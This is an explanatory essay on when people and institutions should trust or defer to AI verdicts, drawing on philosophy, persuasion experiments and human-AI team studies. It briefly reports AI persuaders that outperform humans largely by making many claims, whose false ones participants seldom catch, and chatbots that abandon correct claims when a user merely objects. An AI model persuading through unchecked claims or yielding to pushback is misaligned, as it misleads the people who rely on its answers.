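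The imaginary benefits agency could easily get stuck this way. After three years with one vendor, its forms, training and records all fit that vendor's system. To switch to a rival system that makes slightly fewer errors, the agency would have to justify the cost of replacing everything.

These arguments rest on plausibility, and Finnveden describes them as less solid than the case that AI is important to how people form beliefs. Incumbents do sometimes lose their lead. Google displaced AltaVista, one of the most popular search engines of the late 1990s, within a few years, but users could see for themselves that Google's results were better. Lock-in is more likely where errors stay hidden, as they do when claims are wrongly refused.

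Incumbency is a reason to agree early on a standard but a poor reason to agree early on a product, because a society that commits to one trusted system before anyone has tested it properly may create the lock-in it wanted to avoid. Forethought still favours adopting some tools early, because some product will get the first-mover advantage anyway and careful developers would only give it away by holding back. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how these tools work, so that an audit can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

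### What trusted advice might have been worth in 2020

Reaching an early agreement is worth the effort only if AI advice could one day be very valuable. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman tried to show how valuable it could be by going through the COVID-19 pandemic and asking what trusted AI advisers would have changed.

He thinks spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention before the outbreak would have been worth it, because the pandemic cost more than $10 trillion and experts had long warned about coronaviruses. In Wuhan, local officials had reasons to play down the first cases. An adviser that both they and their superiors trusted could have told the leadership how bad the outbreak might get and made it safer for the officials to report the truth. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other tests for the virus while errors delayed its own.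 An adviser could have told the president how much harm that delay would do and recommended overruling the agency.

Shulman expects the largest gains from vaccines. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production before the trials were complete, should have spent at least ten times more. European governments haggled over prices and, he estimates, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Later, an AI system built by conservatives could have told sceptical conservatives that refusing the vaccine was killing people on their own side.

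The example shows that officials need to trust a forecasting system before a crisis, because finding out whether it is any good during one would take up the weeks in which its forecasts matter most. It also illustrates the veil. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election, while his opponents, Shulman says, were much less enthusiastic about speed until the election was over. In 2018 neither party knew who would be in office during the next pandemic, so it would have been easier to agree on a rule about whose forecasts of vaccine timing to believe.

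But Shulman is reasoning with hindsight. He picks decisions where some experts turned out to be right and assumes that the AI would have sided with them at the time. In January 2020 there was little data, and a system trained on the history of vaccines might have predicted that a new one would take many years. His interviewer raised other objections, including that some things can't be known in advance and that politics is about power as well as knowledge. Shulman replied that some people forecast consistently better than others, which suggests there is something to learn. He added that leaders want policies that succeed, so they could use good advice without first convincing everyone else. He thought that even if only 5% of voters took such advice seriously, they could swing elections.

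### Deliberating while AI persuades

If a society puts off deciding when to trust AI, AI systems or the companies that run them may already be influencing the people debating the question. In 2024, Finnveden expected AI to become much better than people at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

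In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human persuader, without saying which, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

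| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54.

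The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

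Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. Among the 2,782 people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

None of the experiments tested whether an AI can persuade people to trust AI, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A single conversation would also do little to a public debate that lasts for years. Repeated conversations are the more serious danger, because people talk to chatbots every week and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models can also decide which positions the models argue for. Those companies would have a stake in a debate about how far to trust AI.

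Fear of persuasion could also do damage. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, expect that people surrounded by persuasive AI may become more stubborn and dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. If that happens, a society that waits to settle its norms could find it harder to agree even on a trustworthy method.

On this evidence, the best time to deliberate has partly passed, because these systems are already in use while people debate them. But the result for the slowed-down AI suggests that a public inquiry or citizens' jury might remove much of the AI's advantage by taking evidence from human witnesses, or by limiting how much text an AI may produce and how fast.

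### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law on human embryos is a test of whether a society can limit a technology long before the technology reaches that limit. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and in 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers should not keep embryos alive for more than 14 days, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* recounts. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, research must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout) appears, whichever comes first.

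Warnock said the 14-day limit on human embryo research was not entirely arbitrary, but she admitted that having a clear limit mattered more than the exact day. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." Many other countries adopted the same limit.

At the time, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days. Researchers first came within a day or two of the limit in 2016. They can now culture embryos beyond 14 days, and PoliticsHome reports that this prompted scientists to call for a review. Forty years after the Warnock report, the regulator, the HFEA, cited the same advances when it recommended that the government extend the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands has proposed 28 days for Dutch law.

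The case supports the argument for acting early in one respect. In 1990 the limit did not stop researchers from doing anything they could already do, and it was still in force in mid-2026. The case also seems to confirm Finnveden's third step, because pressure to move the limit grew once it began to restrict work that had become possible. However, scientists did not ignore the limit. A laboratory that did so would commit a crime and risk its licence, while asking Parliament to change the rule was respectable and carried little risk.

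Self-interest is only one explanation for the pressure to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research. Researchers know much more than they did in 1984 about what they could learn from older embryos, including about miscarriage and congenital disorders, and the public may have become more willing to allow the research. In a consultation reported in BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, 70 people spent 15 hours on the subject, and most supported extending or modifying the limit. The HFEA acknowledges opposition from people who reject all embryo research and from others who want more work done within the 14 days first. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* discusses whether the limit is still an important moral marker.

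The embryo debate also differs from the one about AI verdicts. In 1984, researchers and their opponents already knew what each side would want, and the only thing they didn't know was when the limit would start to matter. The limit was easy to accept because researchers gave up little by accepting it, and the same may be true of limits on AI uses that nobody can yet sell. A rule that no machine may refuse a benefit without a person giving reasons costs vendors much less today than it will once they have a product that makes such refusals.

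### Whether early rules do more harm than good

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma applies mainly to a trust norm's pass mark, and much less to its rules about who answers for errors or when permission expires. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse. That is good advice for a pass mark, but if a norm is too easy to reverse, the losing party will reverse it as soon as it dislikes a verdict. One solution is to agree beforehand on what will trigger a review, such as a date or a measured error rate. The losing party can then get a review if the system is failing, but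 not simply because it lost.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears that bad rules will become entrenched. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that regulation "invites path dependency" and that nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to take ambitious steps. Early rules might address the wrong problem, or give power to bodies that industry later captures. He also thinks a government needs more confidence in a prediction than a private investor does, because it imposes its bets on everyone.

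The history of Horizon partly supports him, since the rule on computer evidence has been very hard to reverse. But the courts needed some rule, because prosecutors were already bringing computer records to trial. When an institution starts using an AI system without a norm, its staff develop habits that are no easier to change than a formal rule.

Ball makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him. His exceptions cover much of what a trust norm would require, including publishing results and letting outsiders test a system. His warning has more force against a permanent ban on some use of AI, which the exceptions don't cover.

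Other critics object to doing ethics in advance at all. As Lazar (2025) reports in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, they say it lends credibility to companies' marketing, distracts from present harms and rests on predictions that usually fail. He replies that it is worth doing when progress is rapid, the gap between research and widespread use may be short, the possible outcomes differ greatly and people have some way to influence them. He thinks AI meets these conditions, though he admits that the short gap is contentious.

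To limit speculation, Lazar recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within it, ethicists should ask what hazards a capability would create if it arrived, without predicting that it will. They could also prepare something like standard operating procedures, to adapt and use at short notice. He gives the example of algorithmic discrimination, which he says has done less harm than many feared because researchers warned about it early. That is hard to verify, since harm would also have been lower than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated.

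An AI system that decides benefit claims is well within Lazar's horizon, because agencies already use simpler versions. A system that could settle moral disputes is much closer to its edge. Lazar suspects that even radically transformative AI falls within the horizon but accepts that reasonable people disagree. The case for settling details early therefore weakens as the imagined system gets more powerful, even though agreement would matter more.

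### Whether the veil is already thin

Finnveden's first step assumes that nobody knows which side AI will take, but researchers have measured chatbots' political leanings for several years. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated US presidential vote with 18 language models and found that the models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A party that reads such results may not expect a 0.7 chance that an AI tool will side with it. If it expects a 0.3 chance, it does better to keep its even chance in the old contest, so it won't sign the pact.

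This objection is strong for general-purpose chatbots and questions of party politics, but weaker for narrow factual questions. If the two parties in the example know that a model would vote for Biden, they can still predict little about what a careful analysis of employment records will show about reassessment. A model's leanings also depend partly on how its developer trained it, and a method built for a particular purpose need not share them.

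Two parties could also restore the veil one question at a time, by agreeing on the data, the model and the wording of the question before anyone runs the analysis. Registered Reports, which Shulman describes in the 80,000 Hours interview, work in a similar way. A scientific journal decides whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. In his account, about half the findings in leading journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, while findings from Registered Reports hold up about as often as their reported results imply they should. The two parties would have to prevent private trial runs, since a party that had secretly asked the model would already know the answer.

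Shulman has a more ambitious answer for when each side distrusts the other's AI. Each could train its own model to predict accurately, then use techniques for examining a model's internal workings to find out what it treats as true. If the rivals' models gave the same answers, the two sides would have an obvious point of agreement, just as geologists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. This would work only if the models were independent, and models trained on much the same text could share mistakes. A voter with no technical knowledge would also still have to take somebody's word that the exercise was honest.

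### Leaving the question to later AI

Finnveden thinks one of the best arguments against working on such problems today is that more capable AI could help solve them later. He replies that AI might become capable enough to cause these problems before it becomes good at analysing them.

A further difficulty with norms of trust is that the later AI would have to advise on whether people should trust it. Suppose the benefits agency asks the vendor's system whether examiners should defer to its verdicts. A reliable system might well say yes, but so might an unreliable one, and if both are equally likely to, the agency learns nothing from the answer. Asking a second AI helps only if the agency has some independent reason to trust that one. Forethought describes this as a regress and says it is unclear how to make sure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than grow as later systems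 build on them.

People can partly avoid this circularity, however, because they can check some of what an AI produces without trusting it. An AI could search old files for claims that the vendor's system decided wrongly, and an examiner could confirm each one by reading the file. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that systems could build a track record on forecasts and mathematical problems that people can verify, and that people might then trust them on more controversial questions. Whether to extend that trust is also a judgement, since a system could be excellent at forecasting and badly biased about ethics. People would have to decide for themselves how good a record is good enough, and on which kinds of question, before they asked the AI for anything more.

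## How much weight an AI verdict should carry

Users of an AI system with a good record still need a rule for when they disagree with it. Suppose the system at the imaginary benefits agency returns "deny" on a back injury claim, but the examiner thinks the claimant qualifies. She knows the system is right more often than she is. She could adopt its verdict and set her own view aside, or treat the verdict as one strong reason and weigh it against what she has read in the file. Philosophers were debating this choice for human experts long before it arose with software.

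### Whether an AI can be an authority

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than you are to get the answers right in some domain, so whether a source is an authority depends on who is consulting it. A pharmacist is an authority on drug interactions for most customers, but perhaps not for a professor of pharmacology. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts authority with expertise, which requires knowing more than most people in the community.

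On most traditional accounts, an authority passes on knowledge by testimony, which requires an intention to communicate, and knows more than its audience, which requires beliefs. Current AI systems probably have neither, so it is hard for them to qualify as authorities. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), instead defines an authority as anything whose outputs indicate the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what they suggest. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an authority on it, and "authority" would mean no more than "reliable source".

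Bell prefers to set aside the definition and treat an AI as if it were a human adviser whenever the question depends on features the two share. A layperson choosing between two systems can compare their track records and likely biases, and check whether other sources agree with them, much as she would with two doctors. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that accuracy alone makes an AI an expert or obliges anyone to rely on it, but they accept that a person and an AI working together could be both an expert and an authority.

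Whether an AI has beliefs matters little to how much weight its verdicts should carry, because an examiner can measure how often they are right without settling that question. It matters more whether anyone takes responsibility for them. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility for what they produce. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, since a weather model's forecast would be just as good evidence of rain if its makers disowned it. It is more convincing for decisions about other people, because a claimant who loses her income needs someone who must answer to her and can correct any mistake.

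### Preemption and the track-record argument

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. The idea began in legal and political philosophy, where Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that Linda Zagzebski applied his thesis to belief. Lange calls the version for machines "AI preemptionism."

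The main argument for preemption starts from the authority's track record. Suppose the system is right more often than the examiner on claims of this kind, and she wants to be right as often as possible. Her own reasons change her answer only when they lead her away from the system's verdict, and in those cases the system is more likely to be right. She would therefore do better to set her reasons aside and decide by the verdict alone.

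The argument is weakest where it moves from a class of cases to the case at hand. The system may be more reliable than the examiner on back injuries in general but less reliable on this one, because the examiner has seen a letter that never reached the file.

Preemption is most attractive for someone who has no relevant knowledge, or whose reasons conflict so badly that she can't weigh them. Lange adds that some narrow AI systems don't tire and can improve faster than a human expert. He also suggests that they work free of social and economic pressure, but this is doubtful because the companies that build and train them face both.

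People also need evidence to recognise an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. If the examiner must keep checking whether the system still deserves deference, she can't disregard all her own evidence.

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange takes three standard objections to preemption and argues that each is more serious for AI.

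One risk is uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, so a layperson sometimes has a relevant reason that the authority lacks, and preemption requires her to ignore it. If an AI system has an impressive record, she may assume it has already taken her reason into account. She would be less likely to assume this of a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to notice.

Another problem is entrenchment. Someone who grew up trusting bad authorities will go on trusting them if she sets aside the reasons that might have exposed them. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can also shape what people see, and because it does not show hesitation or self-doubt as a human adviser might. The second point is now partly out of date, since chatbots often hedge and display steps of reasoning, though those steps are a weak check on the answer.

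The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from the basis of their own beliefs. A doctor who replaces her diagnosis with an unexplained verdict no longer has any medical reasons for what she believes. If the patient asks why, or develops a new symptom, she has no reasoning to explain or revise.

These objections concern cases where average accuracy is a poor guide, and how preemption affects people's knowledge over time. They don't show that preemption makes people less accurate on average.

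Lange instead defends a total evidence view, in which people weigh an authority's verdict as one strong reason alongside their other reasons. In his version, the user defers by default but withholds deference or reconsiders it if any of four conditions holds.

| Lange's condition | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | A psychiatric claim, when the trial covered only physical ones |
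| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the system often misreads handwritten notes |
| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | A senior adjudicator with an equally good record would grant the claim |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The claimant's surgeon has phoned about an operation that is not in the file |

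This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. A preemptionist could accept the conditions about domain, bias and rival authorities, because they concern whether the system is the best available authority on the case. Only the fourth condition, the surgeon's phone call, lets the examiner count her own evidence about the claimant against the verdict. When none of the four conditions holds, she defers to the system.

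The condition about missing evidence is also the easiest to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a verdict can think of something the system might have overlooked. Lange suggests giving the system the missing evidence and asking for an updated assessment. That works if the system responds to evidence, but some chatbots abandon a claim when a user merely objects, so the verdict might change only because the examiner challenged it.

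Lange claims that his view gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice when one of the conditions holds. It also explains when distrust of an AI is reasonable. He thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

His claim that the view protects experts' skills is less convincing. The Polish endoscopists were free to depart from their AI tool, yet their unaided detection still fell. An examiner who defers on 19 claims out of 20 will get little practice at deciding claims herself, whatever theory justifies her deference.

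### What an override does to accuracy

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an expert on 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong. In 100 cases, the results would look like this:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The expert and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. Together they get 90 cases right if the expert always defers, and 80 if she always keeps her own answer. If she could tell which eight disagreements she was right about, and deferred on the rest, they would get 98.

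Real experts fall somewhere in between. Suppose an expert overrides the AI in ten of 100 cases, correcting four of its errors and overturning six correct verdicts. Her overrides lower accuracy from the AI's 90% to 88%. That is still eight points better than she would do alone, so she may well think the arrangement is working.

The pair's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the expert corrects an AI error, minus the share where she overturns a correct verdict. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if her overrides are right more often than wrong. If she overrode the AI at every disagreement, she would be right only 31% of the time, so she must choose well which disagreements to act on.

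The rule needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers, because an expert may then replace one wrong answer with another and still be wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI can also settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

It also needs adjusting when one mistake is worse than the other. If a wrongful denial does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, changing a denial to a grant is worthwhile if the change is right more than a quarter of the time. If the expert's 31% also holds for denials, she should override every denial she disagrees with, even though the AI is more accurate than she is.

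Preemption and the total evidence view give the same advice if the two errors are equally bad and the expert is equally reliable on every case, because someone who weighed both opinions correctly would always side with the AI. The two views give different advice when the expert knows which cases she is good at. Suppose half the cases are clear and half are hard, and she is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the hard ones, while the AI is right on 90% of both. If she decides the clear cases herself and defers on the hard ones, the pair gets 92.5% right, which is better than either alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this ability in a formal model as "metacognitive sensitivity", along with a term for how much the two parties' errors overlap.

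Overlapping errors change the calculation considerably. In the next table, the AI is still right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, but both are wrong in eight cases instead of two.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Only the AI wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Only the expert wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| Accuracy with perfect overrides | 98% | 92% |
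| Accuracy when they agree | 97% | 91% |

When an expert and an AI tend to make the same errors, the expert can correct very few of the AI's mistakes, and her agreement with it is much less reassuring. Their errors may overlap because developers trained the system on experts' past decisions, because both work from the same incomplete file, or because the expert saw the AI's verdict before she formed a view. An institution can easily prevent the last of these by having her answer first.

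### What studies of human-AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations, with 0.5 conventionally counting as a medium-sized effect. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

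The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case from the meta-analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. The people had overturned more correct AI verdicts than wrong ones. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which include acting on an AI verdict, while MIT Sloan lists content creation among the tasks where combinations work best.

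Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same research group, now covers far more results.

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

The update's 95% confidence interval for the second comparison runs from −0.52 to −0.18. The older figure lies within that range, so teams have not clearly become worse, but they still don't beat their better member. The results also vary widely, and more than 90% of the variation reflects differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular agency.

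People can lower accuracy by trusting an AI too much or too little. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that they may reject a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, interfere in tasks the AI already does better, or fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions about mammograms. More experienced radiologists were also misled, though less. In a 2022 study, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

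These findings support the track-record argument where the AI is better, since people would have done better if they had just followed it. But they are evidence against the idea that adding a weaker source's opinion always lowers accuracy, because people who were better than the AI improved when they used it. Those people must have been fairly good at recognising when the AI's judgement was useful. People who were worse than the AI seem to have lacked that ability as well as skill at the task.

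The experiments did not test Lange's version of the total evidence view, because they didn't tell participants to defer unless one of his four conditions held. But his version depends on whether users can recognise those conditions. The radiologists were specialists reading images in their own field, and they still followed wrong suggestions.

### Opacity and the double standard

An examiner could recognise a bad verdict more easily if she could see the reasons for it. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that people, sometimes including the developers, cannot follow how they reach an output. Some philosophers ask whether people hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold one another. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules demand more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard may exist but is appropriate.

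Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares AI with specialists, whose reasoning is opaque to nearly everyone who depends on them. Ross thinks both sides are wrong to compare it with ordinary people, who can usually explain their decisions. A patient would have to train as a doctor to fully understand her doctor's reasoning, but she trusts him because licensing boards check doctors' competence and can strike them off. Ross argues that if transparency is valuable mainly as a sign that a source is trustworthy, other signs can take its place.

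Ross's conditions for using an opaque model are strict, though. She adapts them from the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can rationally defer to an expert without having examined the evidence or being able to assess it. Ross requires that no person or transparent model has done the task on the same scale, that no transparent model practically could, and that nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits of success must also outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. The benefits agency would fail the first condition because its examiners already decide all 100,000 claims, even if less accurately.

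Robbins took a stricter view in 2019, arguing that opaque systems have no place in morally sensitive decisions such as sentencing or loans, because nobody can rule out that inappropriate considerations played a part. Ross answers that refusing to use a system can also do serious harm, for example in medicine or food production. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubted that people usually have to choose between an opaque system and none. She argued that a skilled researcher can often build a transparent model that performs as well, and said she had not yet found a high-stakes application that required an opaque one. General-purpose language models, which are opaque, have since become common in such applications.

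The licensing board is the hardest part of Ross's comparison to reproduce. Societies trust medical boards because of their long history, and she admits that AI has "a short and checkered past". She suggests counting a model's epochs, its passes through the training data, as a substitute for time. This won't work, because going over the same data repeatedly doesn't show how a model handles new cases. Her better suggestion is that developers could build several models with different designs and training data, and users could see whether the models agree. This resembles Shulman's idea of comparing rivals' models.

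A stricter standard for AI does seem justified, but mainly for testing, because a model's blind spot affects every claim the agency receives, not just one examiner's caseload. Explanations help the people supervising a system less than one might expect. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations did not reliably improve a team's performance when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. Claimants do need explanations, but only when the agency refuses them. They have to know the reason in order to appeal, even if the refusal was correct.

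### Matching the rule to the case

An institution can give AI verdicts different weights in different kinds of case.

| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The AI is clearly better and the expert has no extra information | The verdict settles the case once staff confirm that it falls within the validated domain |
| The AI is better on average, but the expert sometimes knows something it doesn't | The verdict is the default, and staff may override it on listed grounds |
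| The two are similarly good and make different mistakes | Each answers separately, and a third party decides the disagreements |
| The expert is better, or nobody has validated the system | The expert decides first and uses the verdict as a prompt to look again |
| One kind of mistake is much worse | Either the expert or the AI can block the worse outcome |

The benefits agency needs several of these rules at once. Its examiners are right on 85% of claims, while the system is right on 96% of physical claims and 76% of psychiatric ones. If the examiners' errors are independent of the system's, examiners who disagree with the system are right 19% of the time on physical claims and 64% of the time on psychiatric ones.

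The physical claims also indicate the tradeoff in the agency's draft rule, which counts a "deny" verdict as only one opinion. If the 19% holds for denials, granting every claim that the AI would deny and the examiner would grant is worthwhile only if a wrongful denial is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful grant. The agency might reasonably think that it is, but it should state the ratio openly, since taxpayers pay for the extra grants.

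Sending disagreements to a third party can produce more accurate decisions than either deferring to the AI or letting experts override it freely. In the example with the 90% AI and the 80% expert, suppose a second expert, also right 80% of the time, decides the 26 disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. Accuracy rises to 92.8%, and nobody has to judge when to distrust the AI. The second expert must be right on more than 69% of the disagreements to improve on the AI alone, and may fall short because disputed cases are probably harder than average. The agency would also have to pay for 26 more reviews per 100 claims.

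If the agency lets examiners override the system, it should record every override and have its panel judge a sample blind, as in the trial. If most overrides of one kind are wrong, and a wrong override is as bad as letting a wrong verdict stand, the agency can limit when examiners may make them. If most are right, it has found a weakness in the system.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine has no such record to consult. Unless somebody has tested the chatbot on questions like hers, Lange's condition about the validated domain applies, and it is sensible to treat the answer as a reason to ring a pharmacist before changing anything. On moral questions, even an institution with good records could not count the overrides that were right, because it would have no agreed answers to check them against.

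## Moral and political questions that have no answer key

The imaginary benefits agency can count how often its system misjudges a back injury, but it can't learn from those counts how many times worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful grant. Call that number k, and let p be the system's estimate of the chance that a claimant qualifies. Denying the claim has an expected harm of p × k and granting it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the agency should grant whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + k). That threshold is about 33% if k is 2 and about 17% if k is 5. A claimant with a 25% chance of qualifying would therefore be denied if k is 2 and granted benefits if k is 5, and even a perfect estimate of p would not help the agency choose between those values of k.

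The vendor's 92% figure measures the system's agreement with a panel of senior adjudicators, who must have had some view about how to resolve doubtful claims. A system trained to agree with people like them will probably pick up that view. The agency may not realize that it has bought an opinion about how generous to be as well as a measurement of who qualifies.

### Moor's question

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguished a computer's competence, which people can test, from the choice of basic values, which he thought people should keep for themselves.

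How to test competence depends on the kind of decision. Someone who bets on horses decides under what Moor calls clear standards, because each horse either wins or doesn't. If he keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. A professor who grades essays decides under fuzzy standards. Nobody can say how many of her grades are correct, so a colleague has to evaluate her by her reasons. Moor's example of a computer that decides under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could display the rules behind each recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases.

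MYCIN's reasons were better evidence of how it made decisions than a language model's are, because they came from the rules it had applied. A reader can judge whether a language model's stated argument is good, but can't infer from it how the model will handle the next case.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to act as judges or psychiatrists, even if they sometimes reached correct decisions, because they would base those decisions on grounds alien to human concerns. Moor answered that an outsider may lack information and still be competent. For example, a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it has never had one.

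Moor also rejected three plausible bans, which would have stopped computers from making decisions that people want to make, decisions that people make better, and decisions that people could not override. Against the third, he imagined computers that drive much more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever a passenger takes over. The only ban he accepted was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these values, so they have no further standard for checking a computer's choice of them.

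Moor thought this ban would restrict very little, since people rarely change their basic values. But officials set priorities among those values all the time. Nearly everyone wants to support disabled people and to spend taxes carefully, and k is how much of one to give up for the other. Taken literally, his ban applies whenever a developer builds such a number into a system without asking anyone.

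### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Most people let a doctor choose their medicine but would hesitate to let anyone choose their moral views. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference, mostly with human advisers in mind. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes someone who asks a friend whether it is acceptable to eat meat, is told it isn't, and believes this without being given a reason. Nobody would object if she took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer. The puzzle is why it seems odd to take her friend's word on the moral question when she could gain knowledge that way.

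Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions as conveniently as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks something is wrong with relying on it, even if moral questions have objective answers, but he argues that some kinds of reliance are worse than others. A woman might, for example, ask a chatbot whether she may move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home against his wishes.

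She might defer only about how the illness will progress. Howell calls this empirical deference and finds nothing wrong with it in general. She might already believe that her father's safety and his wishes both matter, and ask which should prevail. The chatbot then works as a moral calculator applied to her own values, which Howell finds somewhat troubling, and more so if she can't tell which values it used. Or she might have no view on whether a confused person's wishes count, and adopt the chatbot's. Howell calls this foundational deference and finds it the most troubling. She can easily defer in all three ways to a single paragraph from a chatbot, and may not notice where the medical forecast ends and the moral judgement begins.

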